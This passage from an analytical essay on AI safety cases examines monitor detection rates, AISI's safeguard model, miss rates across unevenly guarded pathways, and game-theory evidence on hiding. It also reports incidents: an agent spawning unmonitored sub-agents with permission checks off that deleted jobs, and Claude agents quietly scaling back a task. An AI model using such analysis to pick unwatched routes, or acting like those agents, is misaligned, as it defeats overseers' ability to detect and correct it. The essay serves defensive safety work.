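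A bound from red-teaming has to come from the red team's best attack, but developers often report an average. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring pipeline. Anthropic reported that one version of the monitor caught 7.5 out of 10 medium-effort human strategies, 14 out of 15 groups of attacks written by models, and almost none of the attempts that used the best human strategy. Only the last figure can serve as a bound, and a detection rate near zero gives no assurance of safety. Anthropic's argument therefore relied on the model being less inventive or less well informed than the red-teamer, rather than on the red team's results as a bound.

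A red team's brief can also be narrower than a summary suggests. Three days after publishing the April update, Anthropic revised its account of a separate exercise on the monitoring it uses during training to clarify that the red team had tested one key component rather than the full system.

### The UK AI Security Institute's example

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show in detail how to use a red team's effort in estimating risk. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Their example adversary is a human novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends over two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with an AI assistant's help.

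The main claim is that the assistant does not raise a certain class of risk above a threshold. Three claims support it: the assistant can add that much risk only by helping novices along one pathway, the safeguards keep the risk on that pathway low enough, and the developer will keep the safeguards in place.

To test the safeguards, experts write a set of harmful requests that should represent what novices would ask for. Red-teamers try to get the assistant to fulfil them, and the developer records how long each person spends. The developer adds the time that red-teamers would have lost to account bans, which a separate team helps to estimate, instead of actually banning them. The result is $E(r)$, the time it takes to get $r$ requests past the safeguards.

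The next step converts time into risk. Let $a$ be the expected number of attempts a year, $D$ the expected damage from a successful one, $f(t)$ the distribution of the time that novices will spend, and $p_A(t)$ the chance that an attempt succeeds after time $t$ in scenario $A$. The risk is then

$$R(A) = aD \int_0^\infty p_A(t)\, f(t)\, dt$$

Safeguards lower the risk by slowing novices down. If a novice makes $Q$ requests per unit of time when there are no safeguards, then

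$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

where "pre" and "post" mean without and with safeguards. Suppose 100 hours with an unprotected assistant would give a novice a 10 percent chance of success, and the red team needed 150 hours to get the same requests past the safeguards. The novice now needs 250 hours for the same 10 percent. If few novices would persist that long, the risk falls. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist with no assistant at all, and what remains is the risk that the assistant adds.

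Clymer and colleagues say that red team members should be more competent on average than the novices and have at least the same resources. The developer pays them well for getting past the safeguards, and they own no shares in the company. They can try the requests in any order. These conditions make it plausible that, for the requests in the set, a novice would need at least as long as the red team did to get past the safeguards.

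Experts have to judge whether the set is representative. The model also relies on the assumption that safeguards only slow novices down, so that they still make the same requests in the same order. This is an attention assumption, and it is probably false, since a person who fails with one request may well try another approach. Clymer and colleagues say that some of the model's six assumptions are false but that developers can make all of them conservative. To make this one conservative, the developer would have to include in the set whatever novices would turn to next, which again raises the problem of completeness.

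They acknowledge that a representative set is hard to write when there are many routes to harm. They suggest testing harms that are especially easy or especially close to innocent uses, since users who can't get help with those probably can't get help with the rest. This resembles the shortcut in the cyber template, and it needs evidence that the other requests are easier for the safeguards to stop.

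The most useful feature here is that testing continues after release. The red team, which may include outsiders rewarded for reporting holes, keeps looking for new ways past the safeguards, and the developer has a month to respond before the risk passes the threshold. In a simulation with example figures, the risk took three months to pass it after the safeguards failed completely. A wrong guess about where novices will look does much less harm if somebody discovers it in time. Continued testing doesn't help with harms that take only a few days, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem. AISI's summary of the work, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, adds that developers will probably have to adapt their safety cases as new pathways emerge.

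### The test and everyday use

The detection rate is the easiest premise to check. The bank stopped 190 of 200 harmful changes, so its true rate is roughly 91 to 97 percent, allowing only for sampling error and assuming the attempts were independent. If the red team submitted 20 versions of each of ten ideas, the effective sample is closer to ten attempts. Anthropic avoided this mistake with METR's human-made attacks by counting strategies instead of individual attacks.

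The rate also has to describe the whole system. To test the second stage of its monitoring, Anthropic inserted five red-team transcripts into a day's traffic, and the filters passed four of them on. Five is a very small sample, and Anthropic regularly updated the filters without measuring how the changes affected what they caught. The bank has a similar problem if its reviewers knew about the evaluation and read more carefully that week.

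These are errors about how well a pathway is guarded, and they would remain even if the bank knew exactly what the agent would do. They are separate from errors about which pathway the agent will take.

### The expected miss rate

Let $q_i$ be the chance that an attempt uses pathway $i$, with the $q_i$ adding up to 1, and let $d_i$ be the chance of detection there. The expected miss rate is

$$M = \sum_i q_i\,(1 - d_i)$$

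Suppose the bank has found two more pathways, and has started spot checks on the test server that catch one attempt in ten.

| Pathway | Chance of use ($q_i$) | Chance of detection ($d_i$) | Contribution to the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitting code for review | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.030 |
| Changing the build settings | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.030 |
| Asking a colleague to run a command | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.032 |
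| Writing to the test server | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.018 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.110 |

The bank expects to miss 11 percent of attempts. If the agent always uses the test server, the bank will miss 90 percent.

If the bank can tolerate a miss rate of 0.2, it looks reasonably safe. But each percentage point of attempts that shifts from code review to the test server adds 0.85 of a point to the miss rate, so the miss rate would exceed 0.2 if the test server's share rose by about 11 points, from 2% of attempts to 13%. The bank can measure its detection rates by testing, but it has no comparable way to measure how likely the agent is to use each route, because it has never seen the agent attempt any harm. Evidence about how other attackers choose targets is only a partial substitute.

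If every pathway had the same detection rate, the formula would give the same miss rate whatever the agent preferred, so the attention assumption would not matter. The more unevenly the bank guards its pathways, the more the assumption matters.

This affects where the bank should spend its money. Raising detection at code review from 0.95 to 0.99 would cut the expected miss rate to 0.086, while raising it on the test server from 0.1 to 0.6 would cut it only to 0.10. But the second improvement protects the bank better if it is wrong about where the agent will act. After the first, moving about 13 percentage points of probability from code review to the test server would still push the expected miss rate above the tolerance, and the worst-case miss rate would still be 0.9. After the second, it would take a shift of about 29 points, and the worst case would be 0.4. A bank that minimises the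 expected miss rate will tend to strengthen the places where it already expects the agent to act.

Repeated attempts by an adversary should help the defender. According to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic argued in August that a model doing harm would probably try several times, that many attempts would happen where there was monitoring, and that staff would probably detect at least one and limit the damage. The argument applied only to reversible harms from internal use, not to diffuse sandbagging.

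In April, Anthropic used a calculation to support the idea that a model would make several attempts. Suppose a model has many good opportunities and attacks on each with the same small probability, chosen to make exactly one attack as likely as possible. It will still attack either never or at least twice about 63 percent of the time. The figure is correct, but in more than half of those cases the model never attacks. Among such models that attack at all, about 58 percent attack exactly once. Anthropic also argued that a model is unlikely to tune its rate so precisely, but that doesn't help the argument if the rate is lower, because then an even larger share of the models that attack do so exactly once.

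Even when there are many attempts, it matters whether the adversary changes pathway. If the bank's agent chooses afresh each time, the chance that ten attempts all escape detection is $0.11^{10}$, which is practically zero. If it picks one pathway and stays with it, the chance is

$$\sum_i q_i\,(1-d_i)^{10} \approx 0.007$$

Nearly all of that comes from the test server. Both figures assume that the bank gets a fresh chance to detect each attempt. If the spot checks never cover the folder the agent is using, they won't catch it however many attempts it makes there.

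## How attackers and defenders choose among targets

The bank expects to miss 11 percent of harmful attempts, but that figure depends on a guess that the agent would use the test server in only one of every fifty attempts. The bank has no attempts to count, so it has to rely on other evidence. Economists have studied how people choose where to hide things and where to look for them, and security researchers have records of what real attackers did.

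### Four boxes

In the 1990s Ariel Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and Dana Heller had students play a game of hide-and-seek. One player hides a prize in one of four boxes in a row, marked A, B, A and A. The other player opens one box and wins the prize if it is there. Both players know the labels and their order.

A seeker who knows that the hider favours one box has an advantage, so the hider's safest plan is to choose each box a quarter of the time. If both players do this, the seeker wins 25 percent of the time and neither player can gain by changing plan alone, which game theorists call an equilibrium.

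The students did something else. Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Fatal Attraction*, report the choices of 53 hiders and 62 seekers:

| | A | B | A | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiders | 9% | 36% | 40% | 15% |
| Seekers | 13% | 31% | 45% | 11% |

The seeker wins whenever the two choices match, so the chance of winning is

$$0.09 \times 0.13 + 0.36 \times 0.31 + 0.40 \times 0.45 + 0.15 \times 0.11 \approx 0.32$$

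Rubinstein and Tversky considered the third box the least conspicuous, because B stands out by its letter and the outer boxes by their position. Both hiders and seekers chose the third box most often. Hiders may have chosen it because they thought nobody would look there, but 45 percent of seekers did. The best hiding place against these seekers was the last box, which only 11 percent of them opened.

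Seekers have a smaller advantage in the pooled data from all six versions of the experiment, some of which labeled the boxes 1 to 4 or replaced the prize with a mine that the seeker had to avoid. Crawford and Iriberri pooled the versions by treating equivalent boxes and roles as the same, and found that 37 percent of 624 hiders and 46 percent of 560 seekers chose the third box. At those frequencies, seekers win about 28 percent of the time.

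Assuming that the adversary will pick the overlooked place is therefore also an attention assumption, because it depends on the adversary and the defender agreeing about which place is overlooked. This is true even though it sounds more cautious than assuming that the adversary will use the obvious entry point. If the bank moved all its reviewers from the gate to the test server, it would still be relying on a guess about where the agent will act.

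### Level-k thinking

Surprisingly, hiders didn't foresee where seekers would look. More surprisingly, seekers favoured the third box even more than hiders did. Crawford and Iriberri explained both facts with a level-k model, in which people think a limited number of steps ahead.

The level-k model starts with an imaginary level-0 player, who doesn't think strategically and tends to choose whatever is conspicuous. A level-1 player expects a level-0 opponent and chooses the best reply. A level-2 player expects a level-1 opponent, and so on. A player with several equally good replies picks one at random.

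In the version that Crawford and Iriberri preferred, level 0 favours the two end boxes most, then B, and chooses the third box least. Suppose level 0 picks the boxes 30, 27, 13 and 30 percent of the time. The other levels follow:

| Level | Share of players | Hiders choose | Seekers choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | Third box | Either end |
| 2 | 32% | B or third box | Third box |
| 3 | 24% | Anything but the third box | B or third box |
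| 4 | 25% | Either end | Anything but the third box |

A level-1 hider chooses the third box because a level-0 seeker is least likely to open it. A level-2 seeker expects this and opens the third box. A level-3 hider expects that and hides somewhere else. Crawford and Iriberri estimated the share of players at each level from the data and assumed that the shares were the same for hiders and seekers. The third box should then attract all the level-1 hiders and half the level-2 hiders, or about 35 percent of hiders. It should also attract all the level-2 seekers and half the level-3 seekers, or about 44 percent of seekers. These predictions are close to the pooled data, in which 37 percent of hiders and 46 percent of seekers chose the third box.

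Crawford and Iriberri illustrated the reasoning with the 2004 poisoning of Viktor Yushchenko, a Ukrainian presidential candidate. One commentator thought that a government wanting to kill an opponent "would not try it at a meeting with government officials". Suppose there were four meetings, and only the one with officials was conspicuous. A level-1 poisoner avoids that meeting because a naive investigator would suspect it first. A level-2 investigator anticipates this and checks the other meetings, so a level-3 poisoner chooses the meeting with officials. The commentator's argument holds for a level-1 poisoner, but a level-3 poisoner does the opposite of what it predicts.

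This makes the model very hard to use in a safety case. Even writers who know which targets are conspicuous also need to know how many steps ahead the adversary thinks, because one or two more steps can reverse the prediction.

### Does the explanation hold up?

The model's main weakness is level 0. Researchers assume no real player is at that level, so they can't observe it directly, yet everything else in the model depends on it.

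Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014) tested whether one version of level 0 would work across several games with the same labels in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?* They recruited 280 students and used 36 sets of labels, each with an odd one out, such as "love" among "hate", "detest" and "dislike". Some pairs played hide-and-seek. Others played a coordination game, in which both players win if they choose the same label, and a discoordination game, in which both win if they don't.

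With four boxes, players trying to match chose the odd one out 79 percent of the time. The model implies that this is also the box level 0 chooses most often. If level 0's choices depend only on the labels, hiders, seekers and discoordination players should also choose the odd one out at least 31 percent of the time on average, after allowing for mistakes, but they chose it 22 percent of the time. With eight boxes, the prediction was at least 28 percent and the result was 16 percent.

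Hargreaves Heap and colleagues also thought the model was too flexible. They counted 18 patterns the original experiments might have produced and found that plausible versions of the model could fit seven of them. In their own games that most resembled the A, B, A, A game, 33 percent of seekers chose the equivalent of the third box, but only 26 percent of hiders did, about what chance would produce.

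In *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*, Crawford (2018) replied that even a naive player can tell a matching game from a hiding game, so level 0 need not be the same in both. People trying to match often use "team reasoning" instead, asking which rule would work best if everybody followed it. Crawford also argued that no rival theory explains why seekers favoured the third box more than hiders did, and proposed combining level-k thinking with team reasoning.

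Level 0 may reasonably differ between kinds of game, but this makes the model much less useful for prediction, because researchers then need data from each kind before they can predict anything about it. Crawford even suspected that a general theory of salience is impossible.

Wolff, in *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model*, measured what people find conspicuous instead of assuming it. When 405 people were asked only to click on one of the four boxes, 21 percent chose the first, 38 percent the second (B), 35 percent the third and 6 percent the fourth. The third box, supposedly the least conspicuous, was nearly the most popular. B was the most conspicuous box in all six kinds of measurement, and the third box was never the single least conspicuous.

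Crawford and Iriberri's model fitted the hide-and-seek data badly with these measurements as its level 0. Wolff could make it fit by assuming that players with several equally good choices tend to pick the more conspicuous ones, but the model still failed to explain a discoordination game. Crawford's appeal to team reasoning doesn't help there, because theorists have defined team reasoning only for games where players want their choices to match.

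Level-k thinking probably describes fairly well how some people reason about an opponent, but it predicts poorly where they will go in a new setting. Wolff's measurements also complicate the lesson about overlooked places, because people may never have overlooked the third box. Several distinguished researchers judged it inconspicuous by looking at the row of letters, and they seem to have been wrong about their own subjects. It is harder still for an engineer to judge which parts of a bank's systems an AI agent will overlook.

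### Conspicuous to the eye or on a list

People don't reliably hide in inconspicuous places. *Predictable Effects of Visual Salience in Experimental Decisions and Games* (Li and Camerer, 2021) describes a game in which a hider and a seeker each chose a point on an image, and the seeker won if circles around the two points overlapped. An algorithm trained on records of people's eye movements predicted which parts of each image would catch the eye. Seekers won 9 percent of the time, compared with 7.1 percent in equilibrium, mostly because both players had chosen spots in the most conspicuous tenth of the image. Few hiders chose the least conspicuous spots. The seekers' advantage was the same when the stakes were ten times higher and when there was no time limit.

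Another of Li and Camerer's experiments is more troubling for safety arguments, because people's choices differed with how the options were presented. They asked 61 students to choose a meeting place on a map without consulting each other. The bridge was chosen by 59 percent, and a spot marked with an x by 25 percent. When other people chose from a written list of the map's ten most prominent places, only 5 percent chose the bridge and 49 percent chose the x.

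The bank's engineers may picture their systems as a diagram with the review gate in the middle, while the agent mostly sees file names, error messages and instructions. Different places may therefore stand out to the engineers and the agent, even if both are equally good at thinking ahead.

### Experiments with language models

There is little evidence on how language models choose hiding places. The most direct test, in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025), used versions of Llama 3.1, which are now old. In each round, the model chose among seven hiding places. The seeker was a program that read the model's probabilities directly and always looked in the most likely place. Perfectly random hiding would have won about 86 percent of the time.

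The larger base model, which had learned only to predict text, won 75.5 percent. Meta's version of the same model, trained further to follow instructions, won 31 percent, and the three other trained versions won between 33 and 53 percent. These figures overstate what a real defender could achieve, since nobody monitoring an agent knows its exact odds in advance. But they suggest that training models to be useful can also make them predictable.

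Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, told models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. All the models nearly always gave whichever answer was supposed to be more likely, even if the difference was only a percentage point or two. When told to answer "1" 45 percent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 2 of 100 separate trials.

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had six newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, play matching pennies, which is hide-and-seek with two places. Foster raised the seeker's prize for a match in one of the places. In equilibrium the seeker should still look in each place half the time, because the hider will mostly avoid the valuable one. When that prize was eight times the base amount, the models chose the valuable place in 95 to 99.7 percent of their replies. In an earlier experiment with the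 same payoff ratios, 96 percent of people chose it.

Foster read a sample of the models' written reasoning, and in many replies the model worked out the equilibrium correctly but still argued for a single option. When the models could draw random numbers, Haiku and Luna did so in most games, and Foster found no statistically clear way for an opponent to exploit them. The other four remained exploitable, giving a well-informed opponent about 4 to 14 percent more than its equilibrium payoff. Agents that can run code can usually draw random numbers, so a developer shouldn't assume their choices will stay predictable.

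Knowing exactly how the options will appear also makes a model's choice much easier to predict. When both places were worth the same, Gemma 4, after reasoning, chose the first-listed option in all 1,440 of its replies as the seeker. When the models answered without reasoning, the letters used to label the options also affected their choices. Qwen3.8 chose an action 29 percentage points less often when it was labelled J than when it was labelled F. A defender could predict these choices very well from the prompt, but not from the payoffs alone. The bank is closer to knowing only the payoffs, because it can't foresee everything the agent will see when it chooses.

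Models and people also differ in which answers stand out to them. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Players tried to choose the same answer as somebody else without communicating. Models often matched or beat people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones, where the shared answer often depended on culture. The models relied more on cues such as the order of the options or which one was in the middle. They did better when told to choose the most culturally relevant answer, but telling them to reason for longer did not help and sometimes made them do worse.

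Models from the same family also agreed with each other more often. The bank may therefore predict what its agent will notice better by using a red team with a closely related model than by asking its own engineers. The prediction would still be rough, because Aharon and colleagues tested models whose goal was to be found.

Models might also fail to adjust their reasoning to an opponent as people do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) proposes that a model chooses a level of reasoning based on the kind of game it recognises, and stays at that level when the game repeats. If this is right, an agent that fails on one pathway might keep trying it. But this is a hypothesis about games, and it would be rash to extend it to an agent with hours to explore a company's systems.

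None of these experiments gave a model a reason to do harm, and all of them told the model what its options were. In real systems, an agent has to find its options first, and the bank's safety case depends largely on whether the agent finds them.

### Moving to another target

Real attackers also respond to defences. US airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in January 1973. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied quarterly figures on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and found that hijackings fell after screening began, but assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking rose. When the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on them fell too, but assassinations of officials outside them increased. Economists call this substitution. The figures can't show that the same people switched from one kind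 of attack to another, but the timing fits that explanation.

Suppose 30 percent of the agent's expected attempts go through the build settings, and the bank stops it from changing them. If the agent gives up on those attempts, harmful changes that escape detection fall from 11 to 8 for every 100 attempts it would originally have made. If the agent instead asks colleagues to run commands for it, the number rises to 20, nearly double the original, because the bank catches only 60 percent of those requests.

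Closing a route shouldn't help an adversary that was already making the best choice for itself, since it has only lost an option. The bank's agent does better in the second case because it had been using a well-guarded route when a less-guarded one was available. Closing the familiar route pushed it towards the one it had overlooked or undervalued. So if a safety case assumes that habit or salience steers the adversary, its writers should be especially careful about what happens when a new safeguard disrupts the habit. Closing a route can also backfire against a well-informed adversary if the defender cares more than the adversary does about harm on the alternative route.

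### Attackers who make mistakes

Researchers on security games study how to protect many targets with few guards. In the standard version, the defender chooses how often to guard each target, and the attacker learns these odds before choosing where to strike. Early models assumed that the attacker would always pick the best target. Later ones allow for mistakes, often through a formula called quantal response:

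$$q_i = \frac{e^{\lambda u_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda u_j}}$$

Here $q_i$ is the chance that the attacker chooses target $i$, $u_i$ is what the attacker expects to gain there, and $\lambda$ measures how reliably the attacker picks the better targets. The attacker chooses at random when $\lambda$ is zero and nearly always chooses the best target when $\lambda$ is large.

In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) replaced $u_i$ with a weighted sum of how well guarded the target is, the reward for success and the penalty for failure. They estimated the weights from how people played. In experiments with 547 people and 11,102 games, defences based on this model did better than a leading method that avoided modelling the attacker's behaviour. Security intelligence experts played more rationally than people recruited online, but the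 model still worked better against them than assuming perfect rationality.

This is good evidence that defenders can gain by modelling an attacker's mistakes, at least when they have plenty of data about similar attackers. But it offers the bank no support for its guess. The chances of escaping detection on the bank's four pathways are 5, 10, 40 and 90 percent. Suppose the pathways are equally valuable to the agent and it knows these odds. If $\lambda$ is zero, it chooses each pathway a quarter of the time, and the expected miss rate is

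$$\frac{0.05 + 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.90}{4} \approx 0.36$$

Any positive value of $\lambda$ raises the miss rate, because the agent then favours the poorly guarded pathways. Even an agent that chose pathways at random would do more than three times as much undetected harm as the bank expects, well above the 20 percent that the bank can tolerate.

To justify its 11 percent, the bank has to argue that the agent doesn't know about the test server or has some positive reason to prefer the gate. Evidence for quantal response doesn't support the bank's assumption that the attacker never considers one of the targets, because quantal response describes an attacker who considers them all but weighs them badly.

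### Where do all the attacks go?

Most opportunities for online crime go unused. People choose weak passwords and reuse them, yet most suffer no serious harm in a given year. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley argued that this is hard to explain if attackers always find the weakest link.

Their answer is that an attacker who targets people in bulk needs a method that pays on average. Somebody's dog's name may unlock that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million dogs would cost more than the names are worth. In symbols, if learning one name costs $c$, a fraction $s$ of the names unlock an account, and each such account yields $g$, the attack is worthwhile only if

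$$s\,g > c$$

Suppose one name in a thousand unlocks an account, and each account yields $1,000. A name is worth $1 on average, so an attacker who spends $5 of labour on each name will lose money. Many of the accounts are vulnerable, but finding them would cost more than they yield.

Figures on software flaws also suggest that attackers use only a small share of the weaknesses available to them. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year by mid-November. According to the security firm VulnCheck, the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

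Developing an attack method takes effort, and attackers who have one that works will often reuse it rather than look for another. This is a reason to think that they concentrate on relatively few targets. Defenders also have limited time, so it makes sense for them to deal first with the flaws that attackers are already using.

But the 1.4 percent includes only detected exploitation, and attackers may yet exploit some of the newer flaws. A defender also can't use the figure to predict which flaws attackers will use next. Concentration can also be temporary. Attackers concentrated on hijacking aircraft until screening made that harder, then turned to other kinds of hostage-taking. A defender who had ignored those because they were less common would have been badly prepared for the change.

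### When labour is cheap

AI could make many more attacks profitable by lowering the cost of labour. If an AI system could find each dog's name for 10 cents, the attack that lost $4 a name would make 90 cents a name. Florêncio and Herley's argument would still be correct, but fewer people would be unprofitable to attack. How many fewer would depend on how quickly defenders respond and how many attackers compete for the same accounts.

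The number of software flaws recorded in 2026 was more than twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck credited most of the increase to AI. If the exploited share was 1.4 percent in both years, the number of exploited flaws also more than doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400, so defenders had more to deal with even though attackers were as selective as before. The figures don't show whether AI helped the attackers themselves or just gave them more flaws to choose from.

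The economics are different again for a misaligned agent inside a company. It doesn't need a method that works on a million victims, because it is already inside the company it might harm, and the company pays for its labour. Its main deterrent is the risk that somebody will catch it and switch it off, which is lowest where nobody is watching. The reasons that criminals leave most weaknesses alone therefore give the bank very little protection if the bank's agent knows about the test server.

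## Logging and monitoring as parts of the system that can fail

Monitoring a system depends largely on its logs, the records that software keeps of its activity. Safety cases usually treat logs as evidence. The bank might cite a year of clean logs from the test server to support the claim that somebody would have noticed misconduct there. But logs are also part of the system, with their own settings, owner and storage budget. They can miss some activity, somebody can switch them off, and people can forget to read them.

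Most component failures get noticed because something stops working and somebody complains, but a logging failure usually leads to fewer alerts, which looks like good news. The low number of alerts may then appear in a safety case as evidence that the system is safe.

### What silence is worth

Suppose the bank starts logging everything the agent does on the test server, and a monitor reads the log and raises alerts. The bank estimates a 10 percent chance that the agent does something harmful there in any given month. When logging is on, the monitor catches nine in ten of those cases. But there is a 10 percent chance that logging is off and nobody knows.

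In 1,000 such months, the agent would misbehave in 100. The log would be off in 10 of those, and the monitor would miss another 9, so 19 harmful months would pass without an alert. So would the 900 harmless months, if there are no false alarms. After a silent month, the chance that the agent misbehaved is

$$\frac{19}{19 + 900} \approx 2.1\%$$

If the bank were sure that the log was running, the answer would be 10 in 910, or 1.1 percent. Silence is still reassuring, but the remaining risk is nearly twice what the bank would calculate if it ignored the possibility of log failure. A better monitor would help only up to a point, because even a perfect monitor with a 10 percent chance of receiving no data misses as much as one that always receives its data and catches nine in ten.

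Real monitors also raise false alarms, so a month with no alarms at all suggests that the log may be off. If a working monitor raises three false alarms a month on average, at random times, the chance of no alarms in a month without misconduct is only about 5 percent. About 141 of the 1,000 months would now be silent, and the log would be off in 100 of them. The chance of misconduct after a silent month would be 7.4 percent, slightly below the 10 percent the bank started with.

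These figures are based on the assumption that the agent is no more likely to misbehave when the log is off. If the agent knew about the fault, or had caused it, a lack of recorded misbehavior would be even weaker evidence that it was behaving well. Waiting longer may not help much. A log that is off in January will probably still be off in June, so six months without recorded misbehavior are not six independent pieces of evidence.

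### From the event to the response

For monitoring to prevent harm, something has to record the event, store the record and review it. The review has to produce an alert, and somebody has to respond in time. The chance of stopping harm this way is therefore a product:

$$p_{\text{record}} \times p_{\text{store}} \times p_{\text{review}} \times p_{\text{alert}} \times p_{\text{respond}}$$

Each factor is the chance that one link works if the earlier ones did. If each of the five factors is 95 percent, the whole chain works only 77 percent of the time. A control evaluation that gives a monitor a set of transcripts tests whether the monitor recognises misconduct, on the assumption that the other links work.

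| Link | What a safety case assumes |
|---|---|
| Record | Something records the activity, and the record is accurate |
| Storage | The record survives, unaltered, until somebody needs it |
| Review | A person or program reads this part of the record |
| Alert | Signs of trouble lead to an alert, and no later filter discards it |
| Response | Somebody with authority understands the alert and acts before the harm is done |

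The web page for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes plans from October 2024 that cover most of this chain. The company planned to store its major security logs centrally, analyse them automatically and by hand, and write playbooks for investigating alerts. Its later incidents show how hard it is to keep every part of the chain working.

An Anthropic employee whose AI use the company didn't log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and these weren't monitored either. Staff found out when one of these agents deleted a large number of computing jobs. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring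 record to check. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks. But it still doesn't monitor every employee or all use of such clusters, so less conspicuous actions by an agent there might go unnoticed.

A complete record can also mislead. Anthropic's monitors rely heavily on the model's written reasoning. In several training runs, that reasoning leaked into the process that scored the model's work, which could teach a model to write whatever earns a good score. thezvi quotes estimates that this affected 5.1 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and between 0.2 and 2.7 percent for other recent models. Anthropic believed the leak had made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring. More than once, the company thought it had removed almost all such leaks, then found others.

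Some harm is visible only when many stored records are examined together. Anthropic has caught several attacks on its customers, made through compromised accounts or keys, only by looking across many requests over time. It is therefore moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, including data from customers who had arranged for it to keep none. This reduces those customers' privacy, and 30 days of data would not be enough to reconstruct a problem that lasted eleven months.

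Anthropic monitors all output from its most common agent software when the model reasons at length. It also monitors both prompts and outputs for 25 percent of potentially impactful actions by common coding agents, 0.2 percent of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and, inconsistently, 0.02 percent of the rest. If the 0.2 percent sample is random, a model would have to make about 350 harmful requests before there was at least an even chance that one had been monitored, compared with three if the rate were 25 percent.

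Concentrating on impactful actions is sensible, but it assumes that other actions don't need attention. According to thezvi, the monitoring leaves out steps in which the model uses no tools, on the theory that such steps can't be dangerous. thezvi objects that a model might use those steps to plan or to persuade somebody, and recommends giving every output at least a small random chance of review. That seems right, since even a small random sample would eventually reveal a common problem that nobody expected. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August 2026 that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents.

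Monitoring can also fail because nobody reads a good record. In a controlled safety experiment, several Claude agents shared a notebook while they looked for training data that could make a model misaligned. One agent became uneasy about the task and wrote in the notebook that it would refine existing methods but stop looking for new ones. Other agents read this and did the same. The automated scores still looked normal, so it was three days before anyone noticed the slow progress and opened the notebook.

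*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, uses this incident to criticise part of the company's argument about diffuse sandbagging. Anthropic had argued that severe slowdowns would be obvious and that its researchers were sceptical enough of the models' work. The commentary argues that people tend to watch summary scores, and that steady scores give a sceptic nothing to investigate. The incident partly supports both sides. Slow progress led somebody to investigate within days, but the agents had also written down exactly what they were doing. In its February report, Anthropic said it would need to reconsider its sabotage argument if models did nearly all the work in a critical safety function and no expert routinely reviewed that work in enough depth.

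According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, the earliest incident in the cybersecurity evaluations that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating went undetected for about three months.

Anthropic's control researchers review about 50 sequences of agent actions by hand each week. A second set of filters keeps the number that low by cutting false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also removed most of the true positives. thezvi points out that this is tolerable if the losses are random, because a model that keeps misbehaving will still get caught. It is much worse if the filters consistently discard the same kind of misconduct, because further attempts will probably get through too.

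In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key giving them access to models outside their assigned work. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. But the access had already been open for several weeks, so the fast response did little to shorten it. A safety case that includes a response time should also include an estimate of how long the steps before the response will take.

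### Eleven months without flags

The largest logging failure that Anthropic disclosed in August involved its blocking classifiers, programs that screen conversations and are meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not screen any conversations on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and judge their answers to help train the models.

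About 50,000 people had around 133 million exchanges with the models on the platforms during those eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The vast majority of these users could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors vetted the users, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the kind of person the classifiers were meant to stop. Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with a vendor, for instance as a red-teamer.

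In its 2024 plans, Anthropic relied on vetting to compensate if it relaxed the standard protections for a trusted partner. On the human-feedback platforms, the classifiers were off and the vetting was also weak.

The traffic carried a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging of whatever the classifiers would have flagged. Anyone who checked the flagged traffic would have found nothing from these platforms. To find a harmful conversation, they would have had to search the raw transcripts.

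The absence of flags could have revealed the fault much earlier. Some contractors on the platforms were red-teamers, whose job was to try harmful requests, so a working system should have flagged conversations regularly. Anthropic's later review flagged 1,197 transcripts, or more than 100 a month. The original classifiers might have flagged a different number, but they were very unlikely to have flagged none. As with the bank's noisy monitor, the complete lack of flags was a strong sign that the log was off. To notice this, someone would have needed to know how many flags to expect.

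### What the later review found

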